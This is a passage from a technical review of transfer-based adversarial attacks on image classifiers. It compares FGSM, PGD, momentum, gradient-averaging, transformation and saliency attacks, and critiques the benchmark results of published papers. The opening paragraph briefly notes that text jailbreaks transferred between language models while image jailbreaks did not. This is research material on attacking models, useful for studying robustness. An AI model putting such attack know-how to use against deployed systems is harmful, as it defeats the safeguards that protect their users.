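This dataset is artificial, but transfer has also failed between large models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes earlier work on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Text jailbreaks transferred between language models, but image jailbreaks didn't transfer between models that connect an image encoder to a language model through an adapter, despite considerable effort to make them transfer. Other kinds of adversarial image do transfer between models that handle both images and text, so transfer seems to depend on the attacker's goal too.

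### Why minimal perturbations transfer badly

An adversarial example transfers exactly when the original and the altered image lie on different sides of one of the victim's boundaries, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out. A single example can therefore transfer even if the two models don't have similar boundaries everywhere.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the decision boundary of a neural network trained on MNIST was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction. A second network's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the first along the same line. Adversarial training of the second network raised this difference to 0.63. An attack with a budget of 5 goes far past both boundaries, which helps explain why it also fools a defended model.

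If the victim's boundary is at 1.96, farther than the surrogate's, a minimal perturbation built on the surrogate reaches only about 1.65 and doesn't fool the victim. Extending the same perturbation to 2.0 fools both models.

A minimal perturbation computed on the surrogate would also transfer if the victim's boundary were nearer than the surrogate's in that direction. This is less likely if the models are about equally sensitive, because the perturbation follows the direction in which the surrogate's boundary is closest, and the victim's closest boundary usually lies in a somewhat different direction.

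Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, observed the effect by attacking 100 images that five ImageNet classifiers all classified correctly. Small optimiser steps produced perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 on the 0–255 scale, which fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. With larger steps, the average change was about 23, and between 61% and 95% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of models.

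Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that searches for small perturbations within the region where the surrogate model is exactly linear. Its perturbations transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a single gradient step on the same networks. For 70% of images, none of the directions it found fooled the victim model.

A perturbation can also go well past the surrogate's boundary and still fail because it relies on quirks of the surrogate that the victim doesn't have. A perturbation that overfits to the surrogate in this way needs a new direction, whereas one that is merely too short will work if the attacker extends it a little. An attacker can tell the two problems apart by lengthening the perturbation and testing it on another model.

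Wu and colleagues show, for one image, a direction that transfers and one that does not, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. They averaged the surrogate's gradient over many noisy copies of the image, then split the ordinary gradient into a part along this average and a remainder. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, a small step along the average changed the predicted label, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

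Carlini and Wagner's κ lets an attacker deliberately push an example past the decision boundary, but its values aren't comparable between models. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes that rescaling the parameters of a common type of network rescales its logits, and the κ needed for an equivalent example, without changing its classifications. If one network's logits are ten times another's, κ = 20 on the first takes an example as far past the boundary as κ = 2 on the second.

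### Large steps and nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the first-order formula. They found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were almost perpendicular, which implies an alignment near zero, yet most of their adversarial examples transferred.

Part of the answer may be that "almost perpendicular" directions can still be slightly aligned, and a slight alignment is enough if the perturbation is large. On GoogLeNet, one of the five models, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. If a typical pixel value is about 130, a root-mean-square change of 23 is about 18% of the norm, more than 90 times DeepFool's average. By the linear formula, an alignment of roughly 0.01 would then be enough to reach the boundary. The cosine between two random directions in an image with 150,528 values is typically about 0.003 in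 magnitude, so an alignment of 0.01 would be several times larger than expected by chance but would still look perpendicular on a chart.

This is only a rough estimate, and the loss is unlikely to stay linear over such a distance. After a single gradient step of this size, 1% to 5% of images failed to fool even the surrogate. Liu and colleagues also found that moving an image along a straight line could make it adversarial, then non-adversarial, then adversarial again. A longer perturbation therefore usually transfers better, but not always.

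Their own explanation is that the models' decision boundaries line up well even though their gradients at the original image don't. Both can be true because the gradient describes the loss surface only at the starting point and may include a lot of local noise, whereas the effect of a large perturbation depends on the shape of the surface much further out.

### When transfer works better in one direction

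Adversarial examples can transfer much better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Wu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with five gradient steps and an L∞ budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but examples from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. They argue that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions.

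The first-order account allows for asymmetry. Two models have the same L2 alignment whichever is the surrogate, but the victim's sensitivity and margin change when they swap roles. The account therefore predicts that some models are easier victims in every pairing, which fits Wu and colleagues' figures for six networks. In all 15 pairs, attacks transferred better to the model that comes earlier in a single ranking from easiest to hardest victim: VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. The same ranking holds for their one-step attack.

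But the easiest victims might also be the worst surrogates, and one comparison suggests that this is part of the explanation. When the attack took five steps instead of one, the transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 rose from 47.6% to 58.7%, but the rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 fell from 19.1% to 15.9%. The victim's sensitivity can't explain that drop. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that noise in the surrogate's gradient hurts transfer, fits better.

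The asymmetry almost disappears between closely related models. Adversarial examples made on either VGG-13 or VGG-16 fooled the other about 91% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports strong transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and from a tiny vision transformer to a larger one, and attributes it to the models learning very similar features. Liu and colleagues didn't find better transfer among their three ResNets than to other models, perhaps because their much larger perturbations transferred well to every model.

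### Victims without gradients, and hand-made features

Some victim models, such as random forests, have no useful gradient, so their gradient alignment with a surrogate is undefined, but they still have decision boundaries. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment, random forests misclassified about half the images at an L2 budget of 1, far more than neural networks did under the same transferred attacks. One tree labeled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

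An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to push at least one pixel across such a threshold in each tree. The forests were much more robust in the malware experiment, where the attacker could add at most 30 features. Guessing between two classes would also produce an error of about half, so almost any small change to the black pixels might have had a similar effect.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether adversarial examples built on a neural network fool classifiers that use hand-made features. The features were histograms of oriented gradients, which count edge directions in small patches of the image. Gradients here are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of a loss. They used a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 as the surrogate, with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

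Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and feature settings. FGSM reduced accuracy more than ten-step PGD in all 32 comparisons, including those at a budget of 8/255. Hsain and colleagues conclude that handcrafted features give no inherent protection, and suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate.

However, they attacked the same images they had used to train the classifiers. The last column shows accuracy on unaltered images that the classifier hadn't seen in training, from their cross-validation with the same feature settings:

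| Classifier | Training images | After FGSM | After PGD | New, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Curved-boundary SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on the attacked training images than on unaltered new images. Much of its drop in accuracy could therefore come from the perturbed images no longer matching the ones it had memorised. The same applies to the decision tree and the curved-boundary SVM. The linear SVM gives the best evidence that the attack does real damage, because it was about as accurate on new images as on its training images and still lost 14.6 percentage points under FGSM.

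Even that loss might not depend on the direction of the perturbation. Hsain and colleagues didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, which could also disturb a count of edges. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can leave some pixels closer to their original values, so FGSM might do more damage just because its total change is larger.

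## What extra gradient computations buy

An attacker who wants an example to transfer can use extra gradient computations to take more steps or to combine several gradients at each step. More steps on their own tend to make transfer worse. Combining gradients improves transfer, but the improvement depends more on which gradients the attacker combines than on how many.

### One step or ten

The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the problem with extra steps. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an L∞ budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Seven of the twelve victim models were ordinary networks, three convolutional and four transformer-based. The other five were defences: an adversarially trained network, three systems that try to clean the image before classifying it, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes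 a vote.

| Attack | Backward passes per image | Success rate on the surrogate | Average transfer rate, 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 99.6% | 21.7% |

The benchmark's printed averages include the surrogate, which shrinks the gap to 2.6 points. FGSM transferred better to all twelve victims. Its lead was largest on VGG-16 (54.6% against 36.5%) and close to zero on the adversarially trained network (40.0% against 39.7%). Much of that 40% is probably the network's error rate on unaltered images.

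The usual explanation is that the extra steps overfit to the surrogate. But FGSM may also transfer better because it makes a larger total change, as with the classifiers that use hand-made features. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel reaches the full 16/255 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three ends only 6.4/255 from where it started. The transfer rates alone can't separate the two effects.

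### FGSM and PGD on malware

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a malware detector, and its figures can be used to roughly check the effect of length. The victim was a random forest of 200 trees that classifies Windows programs from 30 numbers, such as file size and the number of sections. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's own labels. It correctly classified 74.0% of unaltered test programs, compared with 88.2% for the forest.

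The team compared FGSM with ten-step PGD at eight L∞ budgets, from 0.01 to 0.20 standard deviations of each feature. FGSM fooled the forest more often at every budget. Its best result was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. FGSM averaged 36.6% and PGD 30.7%, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. The paper's table lists the advantage as 16.0 percentage points, but that is the relative difference.

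The comparison wasn't matched for perturbation length, since PGD's perturbations were 21% shorter in L2 on average. The length of FGSM's perturbations is proportional to its budget, so we can estimate how FGSM would have done with perturbations as short as PGD's. For example, PGD's perturbation at a budget of 0.20 was about as long as FGSM's would be at 0.154. FGSM reached 52.9% at 0.15, almost eight points more than PGD at 0.20. Interpolating in the same way for every budget except the smallest reduces FGSM's average lead from about six points to about three.

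Length therefore seems to explain around half of the difference. This is only an estimate, and L2 length may be the wrong quantity to match for a forest, because its trees respond when single features cross a threshold.

Alevcan and colleagues attribute FGSM's lead to overfitting by PGD, but their evidence is weak. Their transferability score divides the success rate on the victim by the success rate on the surrogate. The published scores imply a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. That would be odd, since a larger budget should fool the surrogate more often. It also means the score only rescales the transfer rate, so it can't show that PGD fitted the surrogate more closely.

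They also report a p-value below 0.002, but the test treats the eight budgets as separate observations even though all eight use the same programs, surrogate and forest. The attacks changed the 30 numbers directly, but a real attacker would need a working program that produces those numbers.

### Momentum

The simplest remedy for I-FGSM's poor transfer needs no extra gradients. MI-FGSM, the momentum version, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

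gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL ÷ ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ is usually 1, which gives every past gradient the same weight.

Suppose a pixel's rescaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Momentum smooths out changes of direction and makes the perturbation longer, and both effects could help transfer.

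In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its average transfer rate from 21.7% to 33.1% with the same ten backward passes. FGSM averaged 28.7%, but it did slightly better than the momentum version (15.8% against 13.3%) against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

### Averaging gradients from nearby images

Momentum combines gradients from different steps. Variance tuning combines gradients from around the current image. At each step, VMI-FGSM computes the gradient at several random points near the image and forms the difference

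V(x) = average gradient near x − ∇ₓL(f(x), y).

The attack adds this difference, V, to the next step's gradient as a correction, then applies momentum as before. V is called a variance, but it isn't one in the statistical sense. Adding V to the gradient at the same image would cancel that gradient and leave only the average of the neighbouring gradients.

VMI-FGSM takes about 200 backward passes with 20 neighbours at each of ten steps. Its average transfer rate in the benchmark is 48.8%, nearly 16 percentage points above MI-FGSM's.

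A simple model shows why averaging helps and why the benefit runs out. Suppose that each gradient near the image has a part of length 1 that the victim shares, plus noise of length 4. Suppose also that the noise is perpendicular to the shared part and differs independently from point to point. Averaging N gradients leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the noise to 4/√N, so the average has an alignment with the victim's gradient of

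1 ÷ √(1 + 16/N).

If the surrogate's gradient also has a part of length 1 that is unique to the surrogate and the same at every nearby point, averaging can't remove that part, and the alignment becomes 1 ÷ √(2 + 16/N).

| Gradients averaged | Alignment, noise only | Alignment with the surrogate's own bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

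Without the bias, the first 19 extra gradients raise the alignment by 0.50, and the next 380 add less than half as much. With the bias, those 380 add 0.10. To raise the alignment above 0.71, the attacker needs gradients whose surrogate-specific component also varies.

Real neighbours are also less useful than those in the model, because gradients at very close points share much of their noise. This may be why attacks sample so widely. In the tests in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), VMI-FGSM drew its neighbours from a range 1.5 times the perturbation budget. The paper's own attack transferred best with a range of twice the budget, and less well with a wider range.

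### Flat maxima

Other attacks look for a flat maximum, a perturbed image whose neighbours also have high loss. Suppose one image has a loss of 10 on the surrogate, but the loss falls to 2 a short distance away. Another has a loss of 7, which stays above 6 over the same distance. If the victim's loss surface has the same shape but is shifted by that distance, the first image has a loss of 2 on the victim and the second has one above 6.

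A flat region can have low loss throughout, so an attack needs high loss as well as flatness. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to keep the loss high while making the region flat.

RAP, or reverse adversarial perturbation, handles both by raising the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

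maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(f(x′ + n), y).

Before each step, RAP runs a small attack in reverse to find the change to the image that most reduces the loss. It then computes the gradient with that change added and uses it to update the image. The reverse attack greatly increases the computation required. RAP's public code, *Transfer attack RAP*, uses eight steps for each reverse attack and has an option to start these attacks only after 100 ordinary steps. With that option, a run of 400 steps takes 100 + 300 × 9 = 2,800 backward passes per image. Qiu and colleagues give 2,500, apparently because they leave out the update gradient in the last 300 steps.

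PGN, which *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced, subtracts a penalty for steepness from the loss:

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · ‖∇ₓL‖₂.

Computing the gradient of this penalty would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so PGN estimates them from the difference between two ordinary gradients at nearby points. It therefore needs two gradients for each of 20 samples at each of ten steps, or 400 in all.

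Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), an attack by Qiu and colleagues, halves that to 200. It samples 20 points around the image and maximises their average loss minus a multiple of the standard deviation of their losses. Like RAP, it first moves the samples to places where the loss is lower. But it chooses the direction by reversing gradients saved from earlier steps, so the move takes no extra backward passes. Wang and colleagues tested a later version of the method under the name MEF.

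Qiu and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples in flatter regions of the loss transfer better. They ran nine attacks on 100 images and estimated how steeply the surrogate's loss changed around each example. Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between steepness and transfer was −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and −0.87 with Inception-v3.

Individual attacks fit the pattern less well. With ResNet-50, the loss around VMI-FGSM's examples was more than five times as steep as around RAP's, yet the two transferred almost equally well, at 79.3% and 79.6%. PGN's examples were also in steeper regions than RAP's but transferred better, at 89.4%. The attacks also differ in how many gradients they average, so the correlation can't show that flatness itself causes transfer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the link is underexplored. Fan, Li and colleagues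 call the link a "prevailing belief" in *Transferability Bound Theory* and examine it theoretically.

### Transforming the image first

An attacker can also transform the image before computing the gradient. DIM, the diverse inputs method, randomly resizes the image at each step and pads it back to a fixed size. It uses one transformed copy per step, so it needs no more backward passes than MI-FGSM. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DIM raised the average transfer rate from 33.1% to 45.6%. VMI-FGSM reached 48.8% but used about 20 times as many backward passes as DIM.

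One explanation is that a transformation followed by the surrogate acts as a slightly different model. Resizing an image changes which pixels the network responds to, so the surrogate's own part of the gradient changes too. Averaging over transformed copies can then reduce a bias that averaging over nearby points does not reduce.

TIM, the translation-invariant method, is designed to produce a perturbation that still works when the image moves by a few pixels. It blurs a single gradient, because computing one for every shifted copy would take many passes. Its average transfer rate is about 34%, close to MI-FGSM's, but the two methods do well against different victims. TIM does much better than MI-FGSM against DiffPure (32.3% vs. 13.3%) and worse against the transformer Swin (19.0% vs. 28.1%).

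In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) measured how long the full average takes in a related method that shifts the perturbation instead of the image. Allowing shifts of up to k pixels in each direction gives (2k + 1)² copies. The attack took 0.07 seconds per image with no shifts and 13.07 seconds with shifts of up to six pixels, which required 169 times as many backward passes. Liu and Wang therefore average over a random sample of the shifts. Under the noise model above, this should give most of the benefit.

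OPS has the highest score in the benchmark's tables of gradient-based and transformation-based attacks. Guo, Liu and colleagues designed it in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* to combine random noise with random transformations. At each step, OPS draws several noise patterns, applies several transformations to each noisy image, and averages the resulting gradients with the gradient of the unchanged image. Some transformations are chains of up to four operations.

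Guo and colleagues argue that this works because the victim lies close to the surrogate in the space of all possible classifiers, so sampling models around the surrogate should approximate the victim. But they define the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss on ordinary images. Two accurate models are always close by that measure, even if they share no adversarial examples, as in the constructed case with a linear and a quadratic model. The attack is very successful, but this definition doesn't explain why.

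With Np transformations for each of Ne noise patterns, OPS takes T · (Np · Ne + 1) backward passes over T steps. Guo and colleagues varied both numbers together over ten steps, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the victim:

| Noise patterns × transformations | Backward passes per image | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 2,260 | 74.6% |
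| 20 × 20 | 4,010 | 75.3% |
| 25 × 25 | 6,260 | 75.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

The first 750 extra passes added 12.5 points. The next 8,000 added 5.1, mostly within the first 1,250 of them. With very few samples, OPS did worse than DIM for its running time. Guo and colleagues suggest that DIM's resizing is better than most of the operations in their set, and that a small random sample often misses it.

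### Comparing scores with the number of passes

The table below lists each attack's transfer rates and number of backward passes. The first set of rates comes from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, recalculated to exclude the surrogate. The second is the average over the six victim models that Qiu and colleagues attacked using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Both teams used 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and their standard setting was ten steps of 1.6/255, except for RAP. The pass counts come from Qiu and colleagues, except the one for OPS.

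| Attack | Backward passes per image | Wang and colleagues, 12 victims | Qiu and colleagues, 6 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 200 | 48.8% | 70.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 as published, 200 in Qiu's test | 50.9% | 79.4% |
| NCS / MEF | 200 | 75.7% | 89.3% |
| PGN | 400 | 68.2% | 86.7% |
| RAP | 2,500 as published, 3,100 in Qiu's test | 49.8% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 260 to 9,010 | 90.4% | not tested |

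EMI-FGSM averages gradients at points along the previous step's direction. In Qiu and colleagues' test, EMI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and NCS used the same number of passes, but their average transfer rates ranged from 70.9% to 89.3%. RAP used more than 15 times as many passes as NCS and had a lower transfer rate.

The pass counts are less certain for the benchmark, because Wang and colleagues give the settings of individual attacks only in their public code. If they ran RAP for their standard ten steps instead of 400, it needed at most about 90 passes, and its 49.8% is weak evidence of what it would achieve with 2,500. The second column of rates doesn't have this problem, because the same team reported both RAP's settings and its results. The figure of 200 for MEF is also the count for its earlier version, NCS.

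The OPS entry has the widest range, from 260 passes at its default setting to 9,010. At 260 passes, OPS would achieve much more for its computation than PGN or RAP. At 9,010, it would be the best attack in the table but would also need the most computation. Guo and colleagues' own comparison at least partly supports the first possibility. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, OPS at 260 passes averaged 81.1% over seven ordinary victims, compared with 71.1% for NCS and 62.0% for PGN.

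Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does. They blame papers that leave strong earlier attacks out of their comparisons.

The best attack also depends on the victim model. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Qiu and colleagues report success rates against randomised smoothing of 71.8% for EMI-FGSM and 59.7% for NCS. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the success rates against a smoothed classifier were 30.3% for EMI-FGSM and 41.2% for MEF.

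Combining methods can multiply the number of passes without improving transfer, but some combinations do improve it. Qiu and colleagues added several transformations to NCS, which alone fooled an adversarially trained network on 51.9% of images. Adding DIM raised this to 67.0%, and adding TIM raised it to 72.9%. Neither should need extra backward passes, because DIM transforms each sample once and TIM only blurs the gradient.

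On this network, adding Admix, which blends in small amounts of other images, gave 50.4%, slightly less than NCS alone. Admix normally averages over many copies at each step, 15 with the settings in RAP's public code. If the combination used 15 copies for each of NCS's samples, it took about 3,000 passes per image.

### Rankings change with more steps

Most of these comparisons stop at ten steps, and the ranking of attacks can change with more steps. Liang and Pun (2025), in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, ran transformation-based attacks for between 2 and 500 steps, setting the step size to the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps. They also varied the strength of each transformation, such as the maximum angle of rotation.

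These are the best transfer rates from ResNet-50 to a wider version of the same network:

| Transformation | 2 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Rotation | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| Shifting | 68.7% | 98.0% |
| Resizing | 68.1% | 90.3% |

Among the transformations tested, adding noise led by more than six points after 2 steps but came last after 500. Someone who tested only the 2-step attack would have chosen the worst transformation for the 500-step attack.

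The transfer rate rose with the strength of each transformation up to a point and then fell, and the best strength was usually greater in longer attacks. The transfer rate from one vision transformer to another fell from 57.0% after 2 steps to 55.9% after 500 when the image was resized to no less than 90% of its original size, but rose from 59.9% to 71.2% when the image could shrink to half its size. Extra steps therefore helped only when the transformed images varied enough.

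Liang and Pun explain this by treating each transformation as turning the surrogate into a new model. Mild transformations produce models too much like the surrogate, while extreme ones produce models unlike any that people train. A longer attack can fit a wider range of models, so it can use stronger transformations. The explanation fits the measurements, but Liang and Pun developed it from them.

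The team then tuned the strengths of four published attacks and tested them on eight ordinary networks and eight adversarially trained ones. SSIM randomly changes the image's frequencies, STM blends in restyled copies, and BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. The surrogate was again ResNet-50:

| Attack | Ordinary victims, 10 steps | Ordinary victims, 100 steps | Adversarially trained victims, 10 steps | Adversarially trained victims, 100 steps |
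|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 61.1% | 59.1% | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| SSIM | 72.9% | 80.2% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| STM | 75.0% | 80.8% | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| BSR | 83.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 18.4% |

Taking ten times as many steps raised BSR's success rate on ordinary victim models by 7.3 points but lowered Admix's by 2.0. After 100 steps, BSR reached 87.5% with its original strengths, 3.2 points less than with tuned ones. In 200-step targeted attacks, tuning raised BSR's average from 20.2% to 34.1%. The attacker has to find the right strengths in advance by testing them on other models, but can then use them for any number of images.

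The extra steps gained at most 3.2 points on the adversarially trained victim models. STM did best on those models, although BSR was well ahead of it on ordinary networks.

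## Whether saliency-guided attacks transfer

Saliency-map attacks are slow, but there is much less evidence for the common claim that they transfer well. To change one small image of a digit, JSMA needs dozens of gradients and millions of pair scores, while FGSM needs one gradient. Some of the confusion about transfer may arise because "saliency" refers to two different kinds of attack. JSMA and its variants score the pixels and change a few of them heavily. Feature-importance attacks score the values in the network's inner layers, then change nearly every pixel slightly to suppress the important values.

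### A likely source of the claim

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) tested both FGSM and JSMA as transfer attacks. They describe JSMA as reducing perturbations "at the expense of a greater computing cost". They report that the two attacks transferred about equally well for the same total change to the input, so JSMA's extra computation gave it no clear advantage in transfer.

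In the study's main tests, the team made adversarial examples with FGSM, not JSMA. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of them, respectively. The team also used a Jacobian to choose which images to send to the victim while training their surrogates. This procedure is easy to mistake for JSMA, but it is separate from the saliency map.

### JSMA and FGSM on digits

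For the direct comparison, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network as the victim and attacked it from nine surrogates of different designs, each trained on labels the victim assigned. In this test, JSMA changed a fixed share of the pixels instead of stopping once it reached the target class.

| Attack | Change | Average transfer rate, nine surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 56 pixels (7.14%), each by 1 | 14.7% |
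| JSMA | 224 pixels (28.57%), each by 1 | 55.5% |
| FGSM | all 784 pixels, each by 0.4 | 59.7% |

The FGSM figure averages nine rates ranging from 43% to 76%. The team matched the attacks by L1 size, so FGSM with an ε of 0.4 corresponds to JSMA turning 40% of the pixels fully white. Some surrogates did better with FGSM and others with JSMA. If JSMA picks its pixels in pairs, changing 40% of them takes 157 rounds and about 314 backward passes, while FGSM needs only one backward pass.

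JSMA may transfer better than FGSM when the total change is smaller. With an ε of 0.25, FGSM examples from a surrogate of the victim's own design fooled the victim only 22% of the time, compared with 55.5% for JSMA examples. The FGSM perturbations were about an eighth smaller in L1, but the JSMA perturbations were more than twice as large in L2 (15 against 7, if no pixel hits the end of its range), so which attack looks better depends on how one measures the change.

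The examples that made JSMA famous changed only about 4% of the pixels, fewer than any of these examples did. When the attack changed 7.14%, nearly twice as many, only about one example in seven transferred. More than half transferred only when it changed 28.57%, well into the range where people misread many of the digits. When the attack altered 39.8% of the pixels, reducing the size of each change from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the transfer rate.

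### Weighted and Taylor JSMA on traffic signs

Combey and colleagues ran a second test with colour photographs of traffic signs. The victim was a small network that labelled 95.8% of the test images correctly. The attacker could see only the labels the network assigned, and used them to train a surrogate. Again, each attack changed a fixed share of the input values instead of stopping at the surrogate's decision boundary. The team ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 test images.

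The images have 3,072 colour values, so a distortion of 1% means about 31 values and 5% about 154. These are the results for the versions that compute their saliency maps from probabilities, with the success rate on the surrogate first and the transfer rate second:

| Values changed | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.3% / 48.1% | 77.1% / 44.8% | 80.1% / 50.3% |
| 3% | 94.4% / 69.3% | 95.8% / 64.1% | 98.6% / 70.7% |
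| 5% | 98.5% / 76.3% | 99.0% / 71.1% | 100% / 77.2% |

Weighted JSMA fooled the surrogate more often than plain JSMA but transferred less well at every distortion. The weights come from the surrogate's probabilities, so the attack may be fitting features of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. But in the versions based on logits, Weighted JSMA transferred better than plain JSMA by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Taylor JSMA had the highest transfer rate at every distortion in both versions.

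The transfer rate also kept rising after the success rate had nearly reached its maximum. Between 3% and 5%, Taylor JSMA's success rate rose by 1.4 points and its transfer rate by 6.5 points. Combey and colleagues had expected this, so they forced the attack past the surrogate's boundary.

The 77% transfer rate is hard to judge because the test included neither a gradient attack nor random changes for comparison. Random changes alone can fool a network on small images. In the FastJSMA experiments, changing eight randomly chosen pixels fooled a CIFAR-100 network on 15% of images. Changing 154 colour values on a traffic sign to bright ones might also fool a network quite often, wherever they are.

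### Whether salient pixels belong to the class or to the network

Pixel saliency should transfer between networks if the images themselves determine which pixels matter for a class. For example, if a horizontal stroke is what makes a digit a 7, every accurate network should be sensitive to it, and an attack that finds the stroke on one network should work on the others. The digit-like shapes that JSMA added to a blank image seemed to support this, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack produced no such shapes.

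*SparseFool* (2018) gives mixed evidence from photographs. Its attack uses DeepFool to find a nearby boundary, treats the boundary as flat, and changes the pixel values with the largest weights until the image crosses it. On three ImageNet networks, the changed pixels clustered around the same important regions, such as an animal's head, but were spread differently within those regions for each network. The paper concludes that the networks share some information but that the perturbations are "mostly network dependent".

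A sparse attack can fail to transfer even when both models rely on the same region of the image, because the attacker has to change pixels to which the victim is sensitive. To a first approximation, the victim's score changes by the sum of its own derivatives over the changed pixels. Take the earlier linear classifier with ten weights of 1.0 and a margin of 3.92, which an attacker can fool by changing four pixels. Suppose the victim has the same margin and also relies on ten pixels, but shares only five of them with the first classifier. If two of the attacker's four pixels are among those five, the victim's score moves by 2 and its label stays the same. If the attacker changes all ten of the first classifier's pixels, the victim's score moves by 5 and its label changes.

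Changing few pixels hurts transfer more when the attack also stops early. Each changed pixel that doesn't affect the victim model is a large share of the total, and an attack that stops at the surrogate's boundary has no extra changes to compensate. The digit and traffic-sign tests removed the early stop, which is probably why their transfer rates are as high as they are.

### Sparse attacks on large images

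These comparisons include no ImageNet transfer results for JSMA itself. The SparseFool experiments left it out because of its pair search. On CIFAR-10, JSMA had taken 6 to 9 seconds per image, while SparseFool took less than a second. Repeating the traffic-sign test on 224 by 224 colour images would require about 8.5 trillion pair scores per image, even at 1% distortion.

Results for other sparse attacks are discouraging. The table gives SparseFool's transfer rates on 4,000 ImageNet images, alongside the effect of random changes on the same victim. The random changes set colour values to 0 or 255, and altered as many values as SparseFool typically did when it attacked that victim directly.

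| Surrogate | Victim | SparseFool's transfer rate | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-101 | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | 28.2% | 18.2% |

For three of the six pairs, the transferred attack did worse than random changes. The comparison is slightly unfair to SparseFool because the random changes always went to the extremes of the range. DenseNet-161 also needed more changed pixels than the other two networks, so the random test on it changed more pixels than the perturbations transferred to it. Even so, most of the information SparseFool extracted from its surrogate did not help it attack these victims.

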